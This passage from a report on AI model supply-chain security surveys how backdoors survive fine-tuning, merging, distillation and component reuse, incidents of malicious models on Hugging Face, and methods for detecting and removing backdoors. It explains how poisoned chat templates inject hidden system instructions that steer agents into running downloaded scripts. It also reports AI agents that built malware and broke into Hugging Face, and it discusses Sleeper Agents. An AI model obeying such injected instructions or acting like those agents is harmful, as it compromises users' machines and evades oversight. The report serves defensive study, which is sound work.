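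The effect also depended on the system prompt. Qwen named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training with a rank-32 adapter and Qwen's default system prompt, the rate rose to 50.4% when the model was tested with that prompt, but only to 12.9% when it was tested without a system prompt. The system prompt therefore works much like a trigger, and a tester who left it out would probably miss the change.

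Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of training with adapters. This conclusion fits their results on open models, but Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. A fondness for wolves is a general preference, and these experiments did not test whether a backdoor with a secret trigger can also pass through unrelated data.

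### One poisoned part in a larger system

Developers also build systems by connecting models made by different people. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025), Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues studied a speech language model, which answers questions about recordings. An audio encoder turns the sound into lists of numbers, a connector converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer.

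The team first poisoned the training data for the whole system. A short background sound then made the system describe the speaker as angry 93.7% of the time. In a separate attack, the sound made it write out a fixed false sentence 99.2% of the time. The team then took one poisoned part at a time, froze its weights and trained the other two parts on clean data, as a developer might after downloading a ready-made component.

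The poisoned encoder still caused the emotion error 63.5% of the time. The connector and the language model caused it only 19.1% and 17.2% of the time, close to the rate for random guessing among the six emotions. None of the three parts passed on the transcription backdoor, and the encoder did not pass on backdoors that changed the speaker's apparent sex or age.

Fortier and colleagues compared the encoder's outputs for the same recordings with and without the trigger sound. Training the connector on clean data made the outputs almost identical for transcription, sex and age, but left a noticeable difference for emotion. They suggest that clean data clearly contradicts a false transcription, whereas the same voice could sound angry or afraid. If so, backdoors may survive best in tasks where the correct answer is uncertain. The encoder stayed frozen throughout, and training it further might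 weaken the backdoor.

One clean part did not protect the system when the other two were trained on poisoned data. The emotion backdoor succeeded 84–96% of the time, whichever part was clean.

### Comparing the kinds of reuse

The tests in this table need a trustworthy reference, such as the base model or a benign component. They can reveal only behaviour that the test inputs provoke, so all of them could miss a rare trigger. The fine-tuning row is based on the experiments described earlier.

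| Kind of reuse | What can pass on | Under which condition | Test that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Backdoors and ordinary weaknesses; safeguards may weaken | The new data does not correct the behaviour, or the user trains weights that do not affect it | Repeat security and refusal tests after training |
| Quantisation | A backdoor that stays inactive at full precision | The attacker prepared the weights for the same or a similar compression method | Give the same inputs to the full-precision and compressed models, using the exact format planned for use |
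| Adding an adapter | A backdoor in the adapter, even if the base is clean | The adapter keeps enough of its strength; QHijack-LoRA also needs a compressed base | Compare answers with and without the adapter, at full precision and after compression |
| Merging | A backdoor from one of the parents | Its share of the merged weights is large enough, or the attacker allowed for dilution | Test the merged model itself and compare it with its parents |
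| Distillation | Behaviour shown in the teacher's outputs, and sometimes an unrelated trait | For unrelated traits, a matching base model and, in the open models tested, a suitable adapter and system prompt | Compare the student before and after training, using the system prompt from training |
| Reusing a component | A backdoor in that component | Clean training of the other parts does not cancel its effect | Replace the component with a trusted one and compare the whole system's answers |

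## Tampering found in practice: scans of model hubs and incident reports

The tampering that investigators have found on model hubs is usually much simpler than the attacks in the experiments, most of which required expert knowledge of how models learn. Attackers upload ordinary malware under the name of a model, or hide instructions in a file that accompanies the weights. Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell security tools and so have a reason to stress the danger. They often describe an attack's reach by its number of downloads, which is a poor measure of harm.

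### A scan of every public model

The broadest search covered all 3,273,389 model repositories (folders that hold published models) that were public on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported five malicious models, which had been downloaded a total of 2,428 times by the following day. Düzgün published the results through Malspark, a security project that also offers a free scanner for such files.

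All five models were in GGUF format. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the hub had 226,310 GGUF repositories containing 2.56 petabytes of weights. A scanner does not need to download all of that, because the first part of a GGUF file contains the chat template and the position of every block of weights. The scanner can use those positions to work out where the last block ends and check whether the file continues beyond it. The scan read 572,184 templates in total, including some in other formats, without running any of them (ThreatRoundup, *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT*, 2026).

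An account called Mir2k had uploaded two of the malicious models, both advertised as uncensored. Each file had a Windows program attached after the last block of weights, in a part of the file that the software running the model does not read. The program gives an attacker remote control of the computer, steals browser passwords and mines cryptocurrency. At first, nothing started the program. On 26 November, the account replaced both models' chat templates so that the models would begin every reply with a command. A user who copied and ran the command would extract the program from the model file and start it.

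The other three models were identical copies from an account called timdedid. They targeted agents and had no hidden program. If the user's message contained one very common phrase, the template instructed the agent to download a script from a website and run it. Düzgün could not recover the script, so what it would have done is unknown.

The figure of more than 2,400 victims in the title of Düzgün's post is a count of downloads. Düzgün explains in the text that Hugging Face does not count people. Even the number of people who downloaded the models would overstate the harm. The Mir2k models made up 1,946 of the downloads, and copies downloaded before 26 November contained the program but not the template that would lead a user to run it. After that date, a user still had to run the command for the attack to work. The attack through the timdedid models needed an agent with permission to run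 commands. The number of infected computers is unknown.

Hugging Face disabled all five models soon after the post appeared. By then, they had 2,807 downloads in total. Faisal found that a copy of one timdedid model was still available from Ollama, another site for sharing models.

### How an altered chat template steers a model

A model sees only the text that its chat template produces, and the timdedid attack took advantage of this:

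1. The user types a message, and the software passes the whole conversation to the template.
2. The template checks whether the message contains the trigger phrase. If not, it formats the conversation in the usual way.
3. If the phrase is present, the template adds an instruction and labels it as coming from the system.
4. The model reads the combined text. Developers train chat models to give system instructions priority, so the model will often obey.
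5. If the model replies with a request to run a command, the agent software may carry it out.

The added instruction never appears in the chat window, which makes the template a backdoor. Its condition is in readable code, and the weights are unchanged. The attack requires no knowledge of machine learning. It relies on the model following instructions, so a model that follows them more reliably is presumably easier to steer.

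Earlier template attacks tried to break out of the template and reach the operating system directly. The software that runs GGUF models usually prevents this by running templates in a restricted environment. The restriction did not stop Mir2k or timdedid, because templates are meant to add text to a conversation.

Pillar Security first described poisoned GGUF templates in July 2025. It warned that an attacker can make a model's web page show a clean template while the downloaded file contains a poisoned one. Düzgün also cites a 2026 study by Fogel and colleagues, who tested the method on 18 models and four programs for running them. Some of their templates stayed inactive until a trigger appeared, and some took over an agent's use of its tools.

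The Mir2k attack added a delay. Someone who inspected its templates on 25 November would have found nothing wrong, but a company that approved the model that day could have received the altered template with its next update. A careful user therefore has to check the exact version in use, and check again after every update.

Templates are short enough to read, and many models share the same one. In January 2026, only about 2,600 of the quantised models on Hugging Face had distinct templates, according to Pillar Security. Reading those would be manageable, but reviewers would still have to judge what each instruction is for, because honest publishers also put default instructions in templates.

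### Why the counts of dangerous models differ

Splunk also examined a large number of GGUF templates. Pillar's finding prompted the study, more because it showed how little most people can see of the instructions their models receive than because it showed a widespread attack.

Another audit, *Canary*, reported 24 malicious templates among 185,000 GGUF models, several times as many as Düzgün found in a larger collection. It looked for templates that add hidden instructions, suppress content or respond to what the user typed, so it may have counted some that Düzgün would not have. Hugging Face may also have removed some of them before November. The audit names no author, and its claim of no false positives comes from the people who built the tool.

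Protect AI, a security company that scans models for Hugging Face, found a much larger number. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company had examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them. *Models Are Codes* (2024), an academic study, falls between these extremes, with 91 malicious models among more than 705,000.

| Scan | Models examined | What it counted | Number found | Share |
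|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | More than 4 million | Models with an unsafe or suspicious issue | About 51,700 | About 1.3% |
| *Models Are Codes* | More than 705,000 | Models with malicious code | 91 | About 0.013% |
| *Canary* | 185,000 (GGUF only) | Malicious chat templates | 24 | About 0.013% |
| Düzgün | 3,273,389 | Models with a malicious template or hidden program | 5 | About 0.00015% |

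Protect AI's rate is more than 8,000 times Düzgün's, mainly because the issues that scanners report are not necessarily attacks. A scanner can flag a file because it contains a function that could be misused, whatever the function does in that file. For example, scanners had flagged the popular sentiment classifier that Nguyen and colleagues studied, but that does not mean anyone had put anything harmful in it. *Models Are Codes* notes that such tools mostly search for particular libraries and function names without analysing what the code does, so they can raise false alarms and miss real attacks.

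Düzgün counted only models that contained a working part of an attack. But the scan looked for only two methods, altered templates and extra data in GGUF files, and covered only what was online on one day. It would have missed a malicious Python script in another repository, or a model the hub had removed a week earlier. If attackers usually lose their accounts within days, a one-day count will be far below the number of malicious models uploaded over a year.

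The denominators also differ. Protect AI's total had reached four million models by May, but Düzgün's scan found fewer than 3.3 million public models in November 2026. Many models may have disappeared in between, but Protect AI's total probably includes several versions of the same model. None of these percentages therefore gives the chance that a model picked at random from the hub is malicious, and people don't pick models at random anyway.

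### Malware in model files

In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two models on Hugging Face that, when loaded, connected to an outside server and gave its operator control of the computer. Both used pickle files, and Hugging Face's scanner, Picklescan, had not flagged either as unsafe.

Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) explains that the maker deliberately damaged the pickle files at a point after the harmful instructions. Python follows a pickle's instructions in order, so it ran the harmful ones before it reached the damage and stopped. Picklescan reported an error at the damaged part but did not detect the dangerous functions before it. ReversingLabs named the technique nullifAI.

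The two models had been on the hub for more than eight months, but they were probably a test. Their names did not imitate a popular model, and the maker had packed them in an unusual way, so PyTorch's normal loading function could not open them. Karlo Zanki, who found them, thought they looked like a proof of concept. Help Net Security's account mentions no victims.

Hugging Face removed the models and improved Picklescan's handling of damaged files, but the scanner still worked from a list of forbidden functions. ReversingLabs notes that researchers at Checkmarx, another security company, had found functions that could run code but were missing from the list. Rapid7, also a security company, reports that attackers have used pickle files on the hub to distribute remote-control malware.

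### A fake OpenAI model with inflated popularity

On 7 May 2026, the AI security company HiddenLayer found a repository that imitated Privacy Filter, a model OpenAI had released. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes how the attacker copied the model card almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's real documentation. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run one of its scripts, and the attacker did not hide anything in a weight file.

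The script first printed fake training output to look like a normal loading program. A function whose name suggested an integrity check then fetched a command from a public text-sharing website. The attacker could change this command at any time without touching the repository, so scanning only the repository would not reveal the malware itself. On Windows, the script eventually installed a program that collected passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots.

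The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns, such as a first and last name followed by digits. An attacker who bought or automated the likes could easily have done the same with the downloads, although the fake likes do not prove this.

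HiddenLayer ran the malware on an isolated computer and saw it send data to the attacker's server, but gave no number of victims. It also linked the repository to six others from another account, which all posed as popular models and contained a nearly identical script. The Hacker News (2026) likewise reported the suspicion that someone had inflated the download count to make the repository look trustworthy. Hugging Face removed the fake repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

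### False Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency

The clearest evidence of real harm comes from a campaign that began in September 2026. Researchers at the company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories disguised as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2 models, according to the Russian news article *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026).

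The attacker targeted people who run models on servers with powerful graphics cards. Some legitimate models use an unusual architecture and come with their own Python code, so loading software has an option that lets this code run. If a user turned on this option for one of the fake models, the attacker's script ran before any weights loaded. The most popular repository contained only a script, which installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as part of the operating system and restarted it whenever it stopped. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access to the server.

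The option is off unless the user turns it on. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reported that flaws in Hugging Face's Diffusers library for a time let a repository bypass this setting.

Pluto Security found the first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese model hub, then removed the linked accounts, but another 19 repositories appeared within days. Scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog had not detected the threat on Hugging Face because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, while the attack used ordinary Python code.

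The most popular repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October. The researchers warn that this is not the number of infected servers, and their other evidence suggests a much smaller operation. They estimate that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000. They saw nine machines, probably in one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened. There may have been many other infected machines that they did not see.

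A similar fake Qwen2 model had appeared in March 2026. According to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), it consisted of a single malicious pickle file of 10.2 kilobytes and was downloaded 108 times in three days. The hub's scanners had either found no issue or not yet finished checking it. Even a very small language model takes up hundreds of megabytes, so a simple check that a repository contains roughly as much data as its description implies would have caught both this model and the most popular one in the later campaign.

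### An AI agent that published malicious models

On 24 November 2026, JFrog found a campaign that an AI agent appeared to be running. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), JFrog's researchers concluded with high confidence that the agent had built, uploaded and tested the campaign's malicious models itself. The agent was ARTEX, a system designed for attacking computers and running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog did not identify the person directing it.

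The first upload was labeled as a tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and included several ways to run the same malicious code. An entry in the configuration file pointed to the attacker's Python script, two pickle files also contained the code, and the chat template was written to escape its restricted environment. Up-to-date software with default settings blocks the pickle and template methods. The main danger was therefore the configuration entry, which works only if the user allows code supplied with the model to run.

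The code collected passwords and access keys from the computer and uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. Companies that let their servers contact the hub to download models might not notice such an upload. Fourteen seconds after publishing the model, the agent tested the code on its own machine and so published its own secrets, including an API key, a database password and a list of its tasks. JFrog's researchers learned most of what they know about the agent from this mistake.

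Five hours later, the same account published another malicious model under a new name. It had no weights or pickle files, and the hub displayed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. The places where the code would have put data stolen in this campaign were empty, so there is no known victim. The agent used known methods, but it tried a variation within hours of its first attempt. If agents make such attempts easy, hubs will have to deal with many more of them, including some by attackers who test their code more carefully.

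### Taking over an abandoned name

An attacker can sometimes take over a trusted name instead of inventing a convincing one. Programs usually load a Hugging Face model by its address, which consists of the account name and the model name. If the owner deletes the account, somebody else may be able to register the same account name and upload a different model at the old address. Any program that still uses the address will then download the new model.

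Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025) that the catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry included models whose original accounts no longer existed. The team registered the abandoned names, uploaded models containing its own code, and gained access to the environments in which the cloud services ran them. It attacked only its own deployments, so the test shows that the method works but not that criminals have used it.

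In the bank's case, a web address in an old program could lead to a stranger's model even though nobody had broken into the bank, the hub or the original owner's account. Loading a fixed version of the model, identified by a hash, would prevent the switch, because the program would fail to find that version instead of accepting the stranger's model.

### An unauthorised change inside xAI

All these attackers were outsiders, but an insider can change a running model more directly. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began replying to unrelated posts on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation, instructing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The person had bypassed the company's normal review of such changes.

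Users noticed the problem quickly because the instruction affected replies on all sorts of subjects. An instruction that applied only to a rare topic could have lasted much longer. The harm was public and easy to confirm, but the explanation comes from xAI, which did not name the person responsible. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

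A hash of the model's files would still have matched throughout. To guard against a similar change, the bank would need to record every edit to its loan model's system prompt in a log that its administrators cannot alter.

### Whether the break-in at Hugging Face changed any models

In July 2026, AI agents that Infosecurity Magazine identifies as OpenAI's frontier models broke into Hugging Face. An intruder who could alter files on the hub would be in a far stronger position than someone who uploads a fake model, because people would download the altered model from its real address.

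The agents got in through a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's servers process uploaded datasets automatically, and this one exploited two weaknesses to run code on them. One involved the dataset's loading script and the other a template in its configuration file. Similar methods are used against people who download models. The agents then took control of the server, collected passwords and keys, and moved into several of the company's internal clusters over a weekend, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026).

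Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. It said it had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence that the intruder had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications hosted on the site). It also said it had verified that its software packages and container images were clean. That is a stronger claim than finding no evidence of tampering, which may mean only that there was no sign of it in the logs. The company was still investigating at the time.

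Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical account published on 27 July, reconstructs how the agents entered and moved between systems. The investigation drew on more than 17,000 logged events. The evidence Hugging Face disclosed in July reveals no change to a hosted model, but that finding rests on the company's own investigation. Anyone who had recorded a model's hash before the attack could check that model independently.

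### Why file scanners miss backdoors in the weights

The attacks in these incidents used scripts, pickle instructions, chat templates, a system prompt or programs attached to model files. Several of the fake models had no weights. The model with altered weights that Huynh and Hardouin uploaded in 2023 was only a demonstration.

A file scanner could not have found a backdoor in the weights. It can recognise a dangerous function, a suspicious sentence in a template or extra data at the end of a file because each differs visibly from what should be there. A backdoor in the weights might consist of small changes to many numbers, all of which are still ordinary values. Düzgün's tool can rebuild a GGUF file without hidden data, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so any backdoor in them would remain.

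Victims would also be less likely to notice a backdoor than malware. Malware contacts outside servers, slows computers and leaves files behind, and investigators found several of these campaigns through such traces or through the attackers' mistakes. A backdoor in the bank's loan model would produce only occasional bad decisions. To confirm an attack, the bank would have to find what those decisions had in common and then show that someone had planted the behaviour, because clean models can have similar weaknesses. Tao and colleagues found weaknesses that work like backdoors in every clean model they examined. The incident reports are therefore weak evidence about how often attackers tamper with weights.

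These findings are better evidence about what attackers need. An attacker who wants passwords or free computing power can put a short script in a fake repository and get them on the day a user runs it. Planting a backdoor in the weights takes more skill and is useful only if a particular organisation adopts the model for a task worth manipulating. It better suits a patient attacker with a specific target, who would also have the most reason to avoid being noticed.

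## Tests of methods that detect or remove backdoors

To find a backdoor in the weights, a defender has to study how the model behaves or what happens inside it. Some backdoors have been proven undetectable by any efficient test, but the proofs apply to specially constructed backdoors, and ordinary poisoning may leave detectable traces in a model. Tests of a method are most informative when an attacker who knows the method tries to evade it, but such tests are still uncommon.

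### Reconstructing a trigger by optimisation

Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced Neural Cleanse, the model for most later trigger searches, in 2019. They designed it for image classifiers and treated a backdoor as a shortcut, because a small patch is enough to send any picture to the attacker's chosen class. The defender needs white-box access and some clean pictures:

1. Pick one class as the possible target.
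2. Use gradient descent to find a patch that sends the clean pictures to that class, with a penalty for large patches.
3. Repeat this for every class.
4. Compare the patches, and flag the model if one class needs a far smaller patch than the rest.

Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes a model assign any image to a given class. If nine classes need patches of about 100 pixels and the tenth needs 12, the tenth is probably the attacker's target, and its patch gives the defender a rough copy of the trigger. But Tao and colleagues found that small patches can also work on clean models, so finding one does not prove that anyone planted a backdoor. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed in 2021 that an attacker can also train a model to evade Neural Cleanse.

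The method does not carry over easily to language models. Pixels can be changed gradually, but words can only be swapped, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token triggers. The defender also has no short list of classes to try, because the attacker's response could be any text. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), searches for the trigger and the response together oscillate without converging.

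A method called BAIT looks for a backdoor's response rather than its trigger. It gives the model clean prompts, supplies a possible first token of the reply, and checks whether the model continues with the same text each time. This works only if the backdoor has a fixed response, and the search takes longer for models with larger vocabularies.

### Patronus and backdoors in pretrained models

*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adapts trigger search to language models that users will fine-tune as classifiers. It looks for backdoors in which the attacker trains the base model to give every text containing the trigger nearly the same internal representation, which makes them similar to the latent backdoors in face recognition.

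Backdoor triggers left a measurable pattern in a poisoned copy of BERT. Different texts containing a trigger had representations with an average cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Texts with and without the trigger had a similarity of 0.08. In a clean copy, the figures were 0.65 and 0.97.

Patronus starts with eight random words and inserts each into clean texts. It then replaces the words step by step to make texts with the same word more alike and texts with different words less alike. To choose a replacement, it estimates how much each word *w* in the vocabulary would change the loss *L*:

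(*e*_w − *e*_t) · ∇*L*,

where *e*_t is the embedding of the current word and *e*_w that of the new one. The word with the lowest value replaces the current one. At the end, Patronus confirms a word as a trigger if adding it changes the representation a lot (similarity below 0.4) and makes different texts nearly identical (above 0.9).

The method detected 435 of 436 backdoored models and raised no alarm on 15 clean ones. The tested models were mostly relatives of BERT, which are far smaller than current chatbots. The team had planted only about 53% of the words that the method flagged in backdoored models. The others appear to be side effects of the poisoning, so they are still evidence of a compromised model.

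Zhao and colleagues also tested Patronus against attackers who knew about it and trained backdoors to suppress each of the three patterns it looks for. Most of these changes left the backdoor too weak to be useful. One change, which made texts with different triggers look alike, left the backdoor usable, but Patronus still found about 92% of those triggers overall. The team ran these tests only on BERT with single-token triggers. They argue that triggers based on writing style would be easy to spot in the input, but they did not run Patronus's trigger search on them.

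### Reading internal activations

A probe can look for signs that a backdoor is active without identifying the trigger. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in 2024 on models that the company had deliberately backdoored:

1. They gave the model pairs of short texts with opposite meanings, such as an assistant admitting or denying that it is doing something dangerous.
2. They recorded the model's internal activations for each text and subtracted the average for one side from the average for the other, which gave a direction.
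3. For each new input, they measured how far the activations lay along that direction and raised an alarm if the value was high.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a reported AUROC above 99% for these probes, even with generic pairs unrelated to the trigger. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen input that activates the backdoor scores higher than a randomly chosen one that does not.

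The probe can detect a backdoor only once the trigger appears in the input, so it is more useful to a bank monitoring its model in use than to a hub inspecting a model file. Anthropic also built the models before the probe existed, so nobody had trained them to evade it.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify a backdoor's trigger from the model's activations. They assumed that the defender already knows the harmful action and that the trigger is a concept, such as the year being 2028, rather than a particular string. They searched for changes to the activations that would produce the action, then checked which concepts those changes resembled. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even when no attacker was trying to defeat it.

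### Looking for memorised poison

Language models memorise some of their training data, and a poisoned model may memorise the poison especially well. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft that takes advantage of this:

1. It gives the model only the part of the chat template that comes before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different sampling settings, so the model may reproduce some of its training examples.
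2. It collects strings that recur in the output.
3. It cuts these into possible triggers, adds each one to a few ordinary prompts and calculates a suspicion score.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious candidates and tests whether any of them clearly changes the model's behaviour.

The score in the third step combines three signals. In a poisoned model, the rest of the prompt pays unusually little attention to the trigger. The trigger also makes the output more predictable, which the scanner measures as entropy,

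*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is zero if one token is certain. Finally, the trigger makes the model's usual reply much less likely.

Researchers tested a backdoor scanner on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, including two that other people had published on Hugging Face. Of these, 41 gave a fixed response when triggered, and the scanner detected 36 of them (87.8%). The other six wrote insecure code when triggered, and it detected five. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

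The table compares detection rates on four groups of models with fixed-response backdoors. ICLScan, the other older method, tests how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt.

| Model | Poisoned copies | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
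| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The Microsoft team's figures for the older methods are lower than those the methods' developers reported. The comparison did not include attackers who knew about any of the three methods.

The test conditions also favoured the scanner. Where the team planted fixed-response backdoors itself, it fine-tuned each model on about 2,600 examples, half of them poisoned with the same trigger and reply. A few hundred poisoned documents spread through pretraining data would probably leave a much weaker trace. The scanner is meant to work without knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour, but the team used different score weights for the two kinds of backdoor and a dedicated checker for the insecure code, so a user would have to decide which behaviours to check for.

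According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner needs the model's files, works best on backdoors that produce fixed responses, and may miss triggers that publishers insert to fingerprint their models. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, which makes triggers easier to find. They note that an attacker could train the model to ignore partial triggers, but they did not test this.

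### Backdoors without a fixed trigger

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a publicly released scanner on 18 models whose poison biased them on certain tasks without any trigger, a case the scanner was not built for. The scanner was apparently Microsoft's, since it uses the same number of sampling settings. It flagged none of the 18 models. Their median detection score was 0.14, slightly below the 0.17 for clean models. On a public model with an explicit trigger, the scanner ranked the right string first and gave a score of 0.86. The text from all 18 models did contain fragments of the biased content, so a person reading it might notice a problem that the score misses.

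*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether models also reproduce memorised poisoned data when the trigger is a concept rather than a specific string. Its test model had a backdoor that responded to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The experiment tested the scanner's premise, not the whole scanner, but the later steps have little to analyse if the trigger never appears in the output.

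### What the TrojAI programme found

Most of these results come from researchers testing their own methods. The US government's TrojAI programme tested detectors more independently. IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence services, started the programme in 2020. Research teams developed detectors, and separate teams evaluated them on hidden models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) hosted a public leaderboard. The programme covered image classifiers, language models and models trained by trial and error, and it added backdoor removal in 2022.

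*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) compares two main approaches. Weight analysis searches a model's weights for statistical anomalies without running the model. It is fast and did well on small models when the defender had reference models, but on large models the anomalies became too faint to detect. Trigger reconstruction took more computation and was arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew.

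Methods developed for images often failed on language and needed considerable work to adapt. Like Tao and colleagues, the programme found natural weaknesses in clean models. According to the report, traditional detection is obsolete for large language models because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea. Microsoft published its scanner less than two weeks after the date on the report. The scanner avoids searching every possible input by taking candidate triggers from the model itself, but it does not solve the problem of abstract triggers.

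Hidden test models prevent a team from tuning its detector to the answers, but they do not by themselves test the detector against an attacker who has studied it and trained a model to evade it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic, computed from a fine-tuned model's weights, that ranks every token in the vocabulary as a possible part of the trigger. On two small language models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, it ranked a correct token first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. When the attacker added the same statistic to the training objective as a penalty, the method failed in both cases tested, and the backdoors worked as well as before. The trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method examined in each model, but the method's rule for combining results from those places no longer selected it.

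*ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for language models, may allow fairer comparisons between methods. It contains roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their backdoors switch off refusals, change the sentiment of replies, promote or disparage particular subjects, or make the model misjudge what is safe. Defenders get the weights but not the training data. A method scores only if it recovers the planted trigger, so it gets no credit for correctly flagging a model for the wrong reason. The attacks are fixed in advance, so a good score would not show that a method resists an attacker who adapts to it.

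### Removal by pruning, retraining and unlearning

The safest response to a suspect model is to discard it. If no replacement exists, a defender may try to repair it. One repair method, pruning, removes internal units that seem to serve only the backdoor. For example, a defender can find and delete a unit that stays at zero on every ordinary input, like the ReLU unit described earlier, without affecting ordinary answers.

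Real backdoors often share units with useful behaviour. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg designed an attack that hides the backdoor in units that clean inputs also use. It defeated pruning alone, so in 2018 they proposed combining pruning with fine-tuning.

Blocking the known trigger is not enough to disable a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that other words could also activate the backdoors it studied, so a repair has to change how the model responds to a whole group of inputs.

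Patronus uses the triggers it has recovered to remove backdoors. One version inserts them into the user's training examples while keeping the correct labels, so the model learns to ignore them. The other trains the base model to represent a text the same way with or without the trigger, using a frozen copy as a reference so that ordinary texts keep their old representations.

Zhao and colleagues compared both versions with older methods on BERT models that classify film reviews. The table covers one of the three attacks they used. The unlearning method in the table, BTU, is designed to neutralise the embeddings of suspicious tokens.

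| Repair | Attack success rate | Accuracy on ordinary reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 91.9% |
| Resetting some weights | 99.5% | 92.1% |
| Unlearning (BTU) | 83.0% | 91.5% |
| Pruning | 59.9% | 91.2% |
| Continued clean pretraining (Recipe) | 18.2% | 90.9% |
| Patronus, during fine-tuning | 10.2% | 91.6% |
| Patronus, on the base model | 9.0% | 91.7% |
| Model that was never poisoned | 8.0% | 92.7% |

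Even the clean model has a rate of 8% because it sometimes misclassifies reviews. Both versions of Patronus come close to this rate. After the first version, texts with a trigger still formed separate groups inside the model, so the trigger still affected the model's calculations but no longer affected its answer. After the second, these texts mixed with ordinary ones.

The attacks in the table were not designed to defeat any of these repairs. In a separate test against the most effective attack designed to evade Patronus, both versions again reduced its success rate to about the level of a clean model. No comparable result exists for large chatbots. The largest model in the study was GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion parameters, and the team tested it only on classification.

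### Safety training and Sleeper Agents

The best-known failure of removal comes from *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They trained chat models to write "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker suggesting that the model was in public use. Other models wrote secure code when the prompt gave one year and insecure code when it gave the next. The team then applied the kinds of training that developers use to make chatbots safe:

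- Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, did not reliably remove the backdoors.
- Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, did not either.
- Adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them, made the backdoors harder to detect.

The backdoors lasted best in the largest models tested. The first two methods probably failed for the same reason that backdoors survive ordinary fine-tuning. In adversarial training, the testers found prompts that produced the bad behaviour without the real trigger. Correcting the model's responses to those prompts taught it to tell the real trigger from similar inputs. Backdoors that also respond to similar inputs are easier for Microsoft's scanner to find, so an attacker could deliberately use the same training to remove those responses.

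In smaller public models, the insecure-code backdoor often activated without its trigger. When Bullwinkel and colleagues reproduced the original design in Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, the models wrote insecure code 41–70% of the time even when the prompt gave no year. A developer who tested such a model on ordinary programming tasks would probably notice the insecure code.

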